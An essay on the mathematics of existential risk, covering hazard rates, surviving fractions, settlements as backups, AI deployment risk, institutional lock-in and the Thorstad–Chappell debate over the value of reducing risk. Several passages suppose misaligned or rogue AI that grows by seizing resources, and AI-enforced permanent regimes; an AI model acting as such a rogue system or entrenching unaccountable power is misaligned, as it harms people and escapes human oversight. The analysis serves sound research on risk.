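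The model gives a rough idea of the damage from selfish policy. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard is proportional to 1/V^0.8 once safety spending has begun. A government that counted only a twentieth of the loss would therefore accept a hazard about eleven times as high, and the surviving fraction would drop from 65 per cent to a few per cent. It would not drop to zero, because even this government would buy more safety as its people grew richer. It would reach zero only if people stopped tightening their precautions while technology kept advancing.

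The same arithmetic limits how far growing wisdom can reduce the hazard. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that unity would make a large country's government care about at most twenty times as many people as it does now, which is far less than the change pessimists need. In the model, valuing the future twenty times as much produces only one elevenfold reduction in the hazard. Thorstad is also sceptical about patience, because voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

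### Settlements as backup copies

Independent copies, like Eubanks's hard drives, lower the hazard without making any single copy safer, because everything is lost only if they all fail in the same period. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that a civilization can have a chance of surviving indefinitely even if the number of copies grows only as the logarithm of time. Each new copy must be added before the civilization's age has multiplied by 1/μ since the previous one, where μ is the chance that a single copy fails in any period.

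Suppose that each copy is a self-sufficient settlement with a 1 in 6 chance of failing in any century. A civilization starts with one settlement and adds another each time its age doubles, so it has two in the second and third centuries and three from the fourth to the seventh. The risk is 1/6 in the first century, 2 × 1/36 over the next two and 4 × 1/216 over the next four. Each stage adds a third as much risk as the one before. About 77 per cent of such civilizations never fail, and one that reaches a million years needs only fourteen settlements by then. If a civilization instead added a settlement only each time its age grew sixfold, every stage would add the same amount of risk and eventual failure would be certain.

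Partial dependence between settlements does little harm. If half of them always shared the same fate, the civilization would need about twice as many, but logarithmic growth in their number would still be enough. A danger that threatens all of them at once, like Eubanks's giant comet, is far worse, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect such dangers to dominate in practice. Growth is also limited. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of settlements can grow no faster than the cube of time, and the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach. If a civilization had to stop at fourteen settlements, its hazard could not fall below about 1 in 78 billion per century.

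Thorstad objects that settling space mainly protects people from natural disasters. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at only 1 in 10,000 from natural disasters, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. A misaligned AI or an engineered pandemic that could kill everybody on Earth could probably reach Mars too, so living on two planets would be little safer than living on one against these dangers. Ćirković has argued that settlements light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere. Thorstad replies that people will not spread that far for many millennia, and that they would probably not survive a time of perils that long.

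In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall criticizes Thorstad's argument but still finds it hard not to suspect that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

### Shulman's list

In a September 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, the researcher Carl Shulman listed seven developments that he thinks will quite likely bring the hazard close to zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long. The forum's reference page *Time of perils* reproduces the list. For each development, the table adds something that could undo it.

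| Development | Danger it would reduce | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and advanced technology | Natural disasters | A lasting economic collapse |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases | A germ that gets past all of them |
| Advanced technology in neutral countries | Nuclear winter after other countries' wars | A war with no neutral countries |
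| Cheap local production | Breakdown of long supply chains | A disaster that strikes everywhere at once |
| Space colonization | Local disasters | A danger that spreads between settlements |
| Aligned AI, which shares people's goals | Misaligned AI and many other threats | A flaw that many aligned systems share |
| Stable policies, such as treaties that AI police enforce | War with weapons of mass destruction | Corruption or capture of the enforcers |

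Because hazards add, success against six dangers does not help a world for ever if the seventh keeps a constant hazard. Most of the developments also deal only with dangers that people already know about. Aligned AI and permanent enforcement might deal with unknown ones as well, so the case for a positive surviving fraction depends mainly on them. Thorstad's paper does not reach this case. In a footnote he sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. (Someone later copied Shulman's list into the discussion of Thorstad's own forum post.)

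*The discount rate is not zero* argues instead that the risk will not fall to zero, because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing, and more people gain the means to use them. It puts humanity's expected remaining lifespan at about 8,200 years. An AI that was aligned at first might become misaligned, or someone might steal or manipulate it, so people would have to guard such systems forever, as they guard nuclear weapons. Another commenter added that the danger grows with the number of people and organizations involved. A level of safety that is acceptable with 10 high-security biology laboratories may not be acceptable with 100, and a cold war among twenty powers would need much stricter policing than one between two.

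One reader doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and thought this danger alone might be 1 to 5 per cent per century. Shulman answered that a rogue AI is especially dangerous today because it could still grow explosively by taking unused resources. Once aligned AIs had taken up those resources, a new rogue would have no room to grow and would face trillions of aligned systems for every living person. He put the remaining hazard at more like one in a million per century, about as likely as meeting an alien civilization. He left out the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone might shut down, which he called a hole in the argument.

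A constant hazard of 1 per cent per century gives an expected future of 10,000 years. Shulman's figure of one in a million per century gives 100 million years, but it is still a hazard floor unless it keeps falling, and with that floor the chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 22,000. His reply also depends on the aligned systems not failing together. A trillion copies of one AI would outnumber any rogue system, but their number would not protect against a hidden flaw they all share.

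### More AI systems, each of them safer

Each new AI system that people deploy also adds to the hazard. Suppose people deploy 1,000 systems in the first year and each has a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The risk in that year is about 0.1 per cent. Each year after that, the number of deployments doubles and the risk per deployment falls to a third of its previous level.

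The yearly risk is then multiplied by 2/3 each year, so the total over all time is 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 times the first year's risk, or 0.3 per cent, and 99.7 per cent of worlds never fail. If the risk per deployment only halves each year, the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent for ever. Half of all worlds fail within about 700 years, and the rest fail eventually. But if the risk per deployment falls by even 51 per cent a year instead of 50, the total is fifty times the first year's risk, or 5 per cent, and about 95 per cent of worlds never fail.

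Adding up the risks in this way assumes that the deployments fail independently. Suppose instead that all the systems deployed in a given year are copies of one model and either all fail or all work. The yearly risk is then the risk of one system, however many copies there are. If that risk starts at one in a million and halves every year, the total is two in a million, rather than the certain catastrophe calculated under independence. The chance of a catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate risks, whether or not the failures are independent. The reassuring result for risks that fall to a third therefore holds without independence, but the alarming result for risks that halve does not.

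In the deployment example, a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe, so shared flaws make catastrophe less likely for a given risk per system. But they make backups less reliable. A civilization with many settlements is lost only if all of them fail, which is more likely when they share flaws. AI systems that guard against other AI systems resemble the settlements, because they protect people as long as some of them work.

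The number of deployments can't double forever. There would be a billion a year after twenty years and more than 10^33 a year after a hundred. If growth and safety improvements both stop after twenty years, each deployment then has a risk of about 3 in 10^16, which no feasible amount of testing could confirm. The annual risk stays at about 1 in 3.3 million, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. If people keep making the systems safer after growth stops, the cumulative hazard stays finite.

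### Institutions that could last for ever

Shulman's hope for stable policies depends on enforcement that never lapses. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, could make this possible within the lifetimes of people alive today. Past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not create institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. A dominant power with AGI could train a system to enforce a constitution and give it authority over military and police robots. The power could store copies of the system in many places and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

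Forethought also expects fewer disruptions from outside. Once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, inventions will no longer upset the balance of power. A single dominant power would have no rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, even several powers could coexist indefinitely.

Leaders do not have to secure all of this at once. If they were confident of staying in power for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

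Whether such a sequence lasts for ever depends on the risk at each stage. If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and the leaders have a 5 per cent chance of losing control in each, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t. They have about a 43 per cent chance of still being in control after a million years, but are certain to lose it eventually. If the risk also halves from each stage to the next, they have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing it. The methods that Forethought describes might reduce some of this risk, but not all. For example, comparing an AI with its original version can show that its goals have drifted, but not that they were wrong from the start.

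### A permanent tyranny

A regime that lasted forever might almost eliminate the risk of extinction and still be an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes. Such a regime might not need to watch its subjects, because it could design future generations to support it. The paper puts the chance of some kind of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction.

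Where the survival curve levels off therefore depends on what counts as failure. Suppose that extinction is the only danger in the first century of the running example, and that all surviving worlds then lock in institutions that prevent extinction for ever. If a quarter of these institutions are permanent tyrannies, lock-in is a transition with a 25 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. The survival curve for extinction then levels off at 83 per cent, but the curve for existential catastrophe, where the tyrannies also count as failures, levels off at 62.5 per cent.

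Neither curve shows milder losses. In another of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but also make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. Forming it would raise the surviving fraction, although Forethought considers it the worse choice.

### A known floor and a possible one

Many models of the time of perils don't let the hazard reach zero. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities published one in which, by default, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per year once the dangerous era is over. A reader complained that this leaves a civilization with about a 10^−43 chance of surviving another million years. A civilization that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million. In the reader's view, this amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological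 civilization is impossible.

The model's author agreed that a much smaller floor might be more realistic, warned against relying on the default numbers, and said that the risk could also rise. The reader suggested letting the floor decline over time, or treating it as unknown and learning about it from survival.

The complaint is a good one when the forecaster claims to know the floor. A 10^−43 chance of surviving a million years requires almost complete certainty about the floor, and nobody has the evidence for that. Someone who gives even a one in a million chance to a hazard no higher than one in a million per year must put the chance of survival above 1 in 3 million, about 10^36 times the forecast. But the complaint does not rule out a much lower floor.

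### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

The most obvious possible causes of such a floor are disasters that distance between settlements could not contain. The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that spreading to other stars would make them almost inevitable, because so many independent groups could start one. Its examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is a "false vacuum", meaning that it is not in its most stable state. A bubble of the more stable state would then spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

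With such dangers, extra settlements can do more harm than good. Suppose that each settlement has a 1 in 6 chance of failing by itself in any century, as before, and also a one in a billion chance of starting a disaster that destroys them all. With N settlements, the hazard per century is about (1/6)^N + N/1,000,000,000. The lowest hazard is about 1 in 80 million, with twelve settlements. With 100 billion settlements, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, one of them would start such a disaster about once a year.

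*Destroying the universe* puts the probability that we live in a false vacuum at about 90 per cent, but the probability that even a galaxy-spanning civilization could trigger its decay at only about 25 per cent. It considers this very unlikely with the resources of the solar system alone. If somebody in a crowded galaxy would eventually trigger vacuum decay if it were possible, this danger alone limits the surviving fraction to about 75 per cent. Preventing it might take an authority that could watch every settlement for ever, which could itself become a permanent tyranny.

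One reader of the interstellar travel post replied that disasters on this scale are possible only if present physics is deeply wrong. The reader thought almost nothing else could wipe out a civilization once it had surrounded even one star with energy collectors. On this view, such disasters are a remote possibility rather than the probable end of every spacefaring civilization.

Another reader thought distance could solve the problem. If probes leave in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, a disaster that starts near one may never catch the other. The expansion of the universe will also isolate groups of galaxies from one another, and in 100 to 150 billion years nothing outside our own group will be able to affect it. A disaster could then destroy most of what people had built, but not all.

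Separation would protect distant groups from one another's disasters but would also stop them from replacing one another's losses. If no group can send settlers to another and each has a constant hazard, all of them eventually fail, however many there were at the start. For any group to last, at least one would still have to lower its own hazard fast enough.

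## How the surviving fraction changes the value of reducing risk

Thorstad argues that, contrary to intuition, reducing existential risk is often no more valuable when the risk is high, because a high risk also means that there is less future to save. Whether he is right depends on what happens to a world after it escapes catastrophe.

### A constant risk cancels out

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Each century that people survive is worth v, a catastrophe ends all value, and every century carries the same risk r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

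v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. A world that survives it gains this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The action is therefore worth

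fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, whatever r is. In the running example, removing a tenth of a 1 in 6 risk saves one world in 60, and each of those worlds gains six centuries on average, so the action is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk were 1 in 6 million, the action would save one world in 60 million and each would gain 6 million centuries on average, which gives the same value.

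Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might make the action more valuable. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of removing a tenth of the risk.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value, cut this century only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of a century grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| Value grows as the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
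| Constant value, cut in every century for ever | 0.56 | 56 |

Each change makes reducing risk more valuable, but the increase is much larger for people who think the risk is low. He calls the view that the risk is high *existential risk pessimism*, and concludes that pessimists have less reason than optimists to think that reducing risk has astronomical value.

Uncertainty about r doesn't make a proportional cut in this century's risk more valuable either, as long as the risk in each world stays constant. Suppose that half of all worlds face a risk of 20 per cent per century and half face one in a million. The expected future is about 500,000 centuries long, nearly all of it in the safer worlds. But removing a tenth of this century's risk adds a tenth of a century to the expected future in both kinds of world, because the safer worlds have longer futures but less risk to remove. So the prior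 probability of near-zero risk largely determines the expected length of the future, but it adds nothing to the value of the cut.

### High risk now and low risk later

The action becomes far more valuable if the risk is high now and will fall later. Thorstad lets the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and r′ in every century after that. A world that reaches the safer period has a future worth V_safe = v(1 − r′)/r′. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

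fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The second can be very large, because some of the worlds the action saves will reach the safer period. If the risk is 20 per cent per century now and 0.1 per cent later, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. It makes sense for the person to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

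His formula also limits his conclusion about pessimism. The product r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. Action therefore becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 50 per cent per century if the danger lasts two centuries, but only to 10 per cent if it lasts ten centuries. So a pessimist who puts the risk at 20 per cent has more reason to act than an optimist, provided that both expect the danger to end soon.

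### What happens to a rescued world

In this model the later risk never reaches zero. If it falls fast enough to leave a positive surviving fraction, the expected length of the future is infinite, and a comparison of actions needs a time limit. Take a billion years, or 10 million centuries. In the running example's mixture, the secure half of worlds contributes 5 million centuries to the average, and the susceptible half contributes 1.2. Almost all the expected future is therefore in secure worlds, and an action matters mainly through its effect on the surviving fraction:

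increase in S∞ = chance that the action averts a catastrophe × chance that a rescued world never fails afterwards.

The survival curve doesn't determine the second factor. The table compares Cotton-Barratt's sail with the three histories that have identical survival curves (fixed types, random escape and steady improvement). In all four, 5 in 6 worlds survive the first century and half never fail. The action cuts the hazard by a tenth, either for this century only or permanently. In the sail history, it cuts the risk of each attempt from 50 to 45 per cent.

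| History | S∞ if the cut lasts a century | S∞ if the cut lasts for ever | Expected centuries gained from a one-century cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Random escape | 50.8% | 52.6% | 84,000 |
| Steady improvement | 50.9% | 53.6% | 92,000 |
| Sail | 51.7% | 55% | 167,000 |

The one-century cut raises the chance of surviving this century by about 1.5 percentage points in every row, but its value differs by a factor of about 4 million between the first row and the last.

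If each world's type is fixed, the action rescues only susceptible worlds, because secure worlds never need rescuing. The rescued worlds will still fail later, so the action adds only about four years on average. Even halving the hazard of the susceptible worlds for ever would add only 1.2 centuries. Worlds that survive the first century have a 60 per cent chance of never failing, but this figure does not apply to the rescued worlds, which are all certain to fail. Raising the surviving fraction would require turning susceptible worlds into secure ones. Doing that for one susceptible world in a hundred would be worth 50,000 centuries.

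With random escape, a rescued world returns to danger with an even chance of reaching safety before the next catastrophe. Under steady improvement, a rescued world has the same prospects as any other world of its age. In the sail history, a rescued world has put up the sail and is permanently safe, so making the transition safer directly raises the surviving fraction.

In the defective Gompertz model, the surviving fraction is exp(−μ/β), where μ is the initial hazard and β is its rate of decline. In the running example, if the hazard halves every century, cutting μ by a tenth raises the surviving fraction from 69.4 to 72.0 per cent. Increasing β by a tenth instead raises it to 71.8 per cent.

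The value of cutting μ by a tenth depends on the total hazard μ/β. The cut adds 0.9 percentage points to the surviving fraction when the total hazard is 0.1, 3.9 when it is 1, 0.4 when it is 5, and less than 0.01 when it is 10. A more pessimistic estimate of the total hazard therefore makes the cut more valuable up to about 1, where the surviving fraction is 37 per cent, and less valuable beyond that. The gain is small at both extremes because a nearly secure world would probably survive without the cut and a nearly doomed one would probably fail despite it.

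### One constant risk or two stages

Bostrom estimated the value of reducing existential risk using a scenario in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. That future contains more than 10^16 lives, so reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a post Eevee shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad objects that this seemingly tiny reduction is enormous.

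Bostrom's figure refers to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. An action can add one in 100 million to the chance of surviving that long only if the resulting chance is at least one in 100 million. If the risk is constant, it can then be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (the post gives 1.6). If the present risk is put at 20 per cent per century, the action would have to cut it more than 100,000-fold in every century.

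A commenter, Dan_Keys, found this confusing. He already thought humanity had a better than one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, and asked whether this meant the cut had already happened. He preferred to divide the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving the next billion. The chance of surviving both is one in a million. If people can affect only the first stage, they would have to raise the chance of surviving it from 1 to 1.01 per cent to add one in 100 million to the total.

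Raising the chance of surviving ten centuries from 1 to 1.01 per cent is a modest change. A 1 per cent chance corresponds to a constant risk of about 36.9 per cent per century. Reaching 1.01 per cent by acting in this century alone would require cutting this century's risk to 36.3 per cent, a reduction of less than a fiftieth.

Thorstad replied that one could roughly treat a constant risk as an average over all centuries if the risk doesn't vary much. He warned that using the average overvalues the future if most of the danger comes early. For example, a constant risk of about 1.4 in a million per century gives the same chance of surviving the billion years as Dan's figures, but an expected future of about 720,000 centuries instead of 11,000.

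But using the average undervalues action even more than it overvalues the future. In Dan's two-stage model, his cut of less than a fiftieth in this century's risk adds about 110 centuries to the expected future. Under the constant risk, the same proportional cut is worth fv, or less than two years. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's number depends on an unstated and demanding assumption that risk will be low in later centuries. However, people acting today don't have to bring about that low risk themselves, because it only has to be reasonably likely to follow.

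Thorstad also replied that someone still has to argue for the low later risk, because assigning a probability to such a future is a claim that itself needs an argument. Dan's 0.01 per cent implies a risk of about one in a million per century after the first thousand years.

### A 1 per cent chance of high stakes

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if a model that deserves 99 per cent credence implies low ones. He criticizes Thorstad for concluding that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false" as if that settled the matter. Chappell says that anyone who wants to show that the stakes are low must show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

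His arithmetic is correct. Suppose a person assigns 99 per cent probability to a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, and 1 per cent to the same risk for two centuries followed by a risk of one in 10,000 per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, or about 1.7 on average. The second hypothesis accounts for 94 per cent of that average, despite its low probability.

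But the 1 per cent has to be assigned to a hypothesis under which action matters. In the earlier post *x-risk agnosticism*, Chappell guesses that the risk is most likely so low in every century that no catastrophe ever happens. That would make a long future likely, but because the risk would already be low this century, this possibility adds at most fv to the value of reducing it. His case depends on the other possibilities he mentions, in which aligned AI or spreading to other stars makes later centuries much safer than this one.

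A reader asked whether the claim about a 1 per cent chance was true as stated. Chappell answered that such a chance by itself makes the expected stakes high, but that other high stakes could outweigh it. One example would be a permanent tyranny worse than extinction, if saving the world also made such a tyranny more likely.

Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls Chappell's argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and has little evidence behind it, and that its defenders assign it a substantial probability without supplying more evidence. He points out that anybody can name a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a probability below 10^−100. He argues that most strong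 claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities because so many of them are mutually incompatible.

This last argument works for very specific claims, but lasting security is a broad one. It includes countless detailed futures in which the risk becomes low and stays low, and their probabilities add up. Counting the hypotheses cannot settle whether the total is large or tiny, since one can divide either the secure or the insecure futures as finely as one likes.

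Thorstad makes a stronger point about the exact form of the hypothesis. He allows that some versions may be fairly plausible, but says that very high estimates of value often require four things together: a risk of 10 to 20 per cent this century, a fall in risk within a few centuries, a fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, and no later exceptions for a million or a billion years. Even rare exceptions can greatly shorten the expected future. Suppose the risk after the dangerous period is one in 10,000 per century, except that it returns to 20 per cent in every hundredth century. The expected future of a world that survives the dangerous period is then about 480 centuries, compared with 10,000 without the exceptions. If the bad centuries kept returning, the surviving fraction would be zero even if the ordinary risk kept falling towards zero.

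The other requirements are less strict than the list suggests, because reducing risk still has some value under weaker versions of them. If the later risk is one in 10,000 per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 160 centuries when the risk in this century and the next is 20 per cent, and ten centuries when it is 1 per cent. An expected value adds up the contributions of all the versions, so critics have to show more than that the most favourable one is improbable.

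In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible before hearing any argument. He finds Shulman's case for lasting stability fairly plausible and some of Thorstad's near-zero probabilities extreme. He thinks neither side can treat its own prior as the default and demand that the other argue against it. That is fair, but it doesn't settle what the probability should be. The mathematics supports Chappell's view of how a given probability affects expected value, but also Thorstad's point that the probability needs to be justified.

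### Why 5 per cent?

Rendall tries to supply the number by giving a 5 or 10 per cent probability to some development that ensures long-term survival. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he supports this estimate with a remark by Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. If so, Rendall says, people who care about the far future need not rely on tiny probabilities.

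In the example with a later risk of one in 10,000, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 0.9, 8 or 80 centuries at probabilities of 0.5, 5 and 50 per cent respectively. The choice of probability therefore affects how this action compares with others, but even the lowest value is about nine times the tenth of a century that the action is worth under a constant risk. Thorstad doubts that the probability of the four-part hypothesis must be even as high as 10^−5 or 10^−15. At 10^−15, the hypothesis would add practically nothing here.

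Beckstead's appeal to modesty also has a weakness, which Toby Crisford raised in a comment under Chappell's post. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a very long future sounds more modest than someone who gives it 10^−20. But the first person must believe that the risk in most later centuries, given survival until then, will be extremely small. Chappell suggested a risk of 1 in 1,000 in the 50th century that then halves every century. Crisford answered that this would put the risk at about 10^−18 by the 100th century, which sounds overconfident too.

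Crisford later withdrew the objection after realizing that the expected length of the future is already infinite if the risk in the Nth century falls only as 1/N, so nobody has to claim such tiny risks so soon. This is correct as long as the risk is no higher than 1/N, although at 1/N every world still eventually fails.

The value of reducing risk still depends on why the risk falls over time. In the running example, with hazard c/(1 + t) and the future again limited to a billion years, cutting this century's hazard by a tenth is worth about 3,600 centuries if every world's hazard falls this way. If the same survival curve comes from constant but unknown hazards, the worlds saved by the cut tend to be the dangerous ones, so the cut is worth less than a tenth of a century.

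### Plausible futures that are hard to make more likely

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes there is a 10 per cent chance that people can ever reach a state of almost no risk. If they can, a world saved from one catastrophe is supposed to have a 10 per cent chance of getting there before something else destroys it. Reducing risk is then one hundredth as valuable as it would be if every rescued world became secure. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this factor of 100 makes little difference when up to 10^52 future lives are at stake.

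One commenter noted that this means the argument needs a technology that can remove the other dangers, as well as a dangerous technology and a large future. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept that. Another objected to the author's appeal to possible futures of infinite value, because if one action has infinite expected value, so do all the others. For survival, comparing the surviving fractions avoids this problem. An action that raises S∞ by 2 percentage points gives a longer expected future than one that raises it by 1, when both are measured up to the same sufficiently distant time limit.

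Another objection is that a secure future is plausible but people can't do much to make it more likely. In the forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked for replies to Thorstad. In the discussion, Vasco Grilo granted that the yearly risk might keep falling, but did not think this was enough to make reducing it today so valuable.

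The objection is logically sound, and the model with fixed types is an example of it. Half of all worlds in that model are secure, but cutting the hazard makes none of the others secure. The benefit also fades under a constant hazard. Cutting this century's hazard by a tenth raises the chance of surviving one century by 1.5 percentage points, the chance of surviving ten by 0.3, and the chance of surviving a hundred by practically nothing. Under steady improvement, however, the increase levels off permanently at 0.9 points. Using the objection therefore requires a reason to expect rescued worlds to fail later, beyond the mere possibility that they will.

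The other factor in the formula, the chance that an action averts a catastrophe, can also be tiny. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) points out that a disaster may be very likely while any one person has almost no chance of preventing it. A Pascal's mugging is an offer of an enormous reward at a tiny probability, which seems foolish to accept even when its expected value is high. So a high estimate of existential risk does not by itself show that safety work differs from such an offer.

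By a rough calculation, reducing risk can be worthwhile even if lasting security is very unlikely. *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Let p be the chance that the rescued world lasts a billion years with a constant population of a billion, as in Bostrom's scenario. Each dollar then buys 10,000 × p years of human life on average. If charities could otherwise buy a year of life for $100, the spending on AI would do more good whenever p is above one in a million.

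At Rendall's 5 per cent, the spending on AI would do 50,000 times as much good. Thorstad answers such large ratios with a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". Each doubt, such as whether the future will be good or whether one should maximize expected value at all, removes some of the advantage, and defenders cannot keep replying that a small probability is enough. From Rendall's figure, four further doubts that each cut the value tenfold would leave the spending on AI doing five times as much good as the alternative, and a fifth would leave it doing half as much.

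Some people also refuse to act on sufficiently small probabilities, however much is at stake. On the figures above, spending a billion dollars has a 1 in 2 million chance of securing a billion years that humanity would otherwise have lost. Thorstad mentions cut-offs proposed by Condorcet (about 10^−5), Borel (10^−6) and Monton (5 × 10^−16). This chance is below the first two and a billion times the third.
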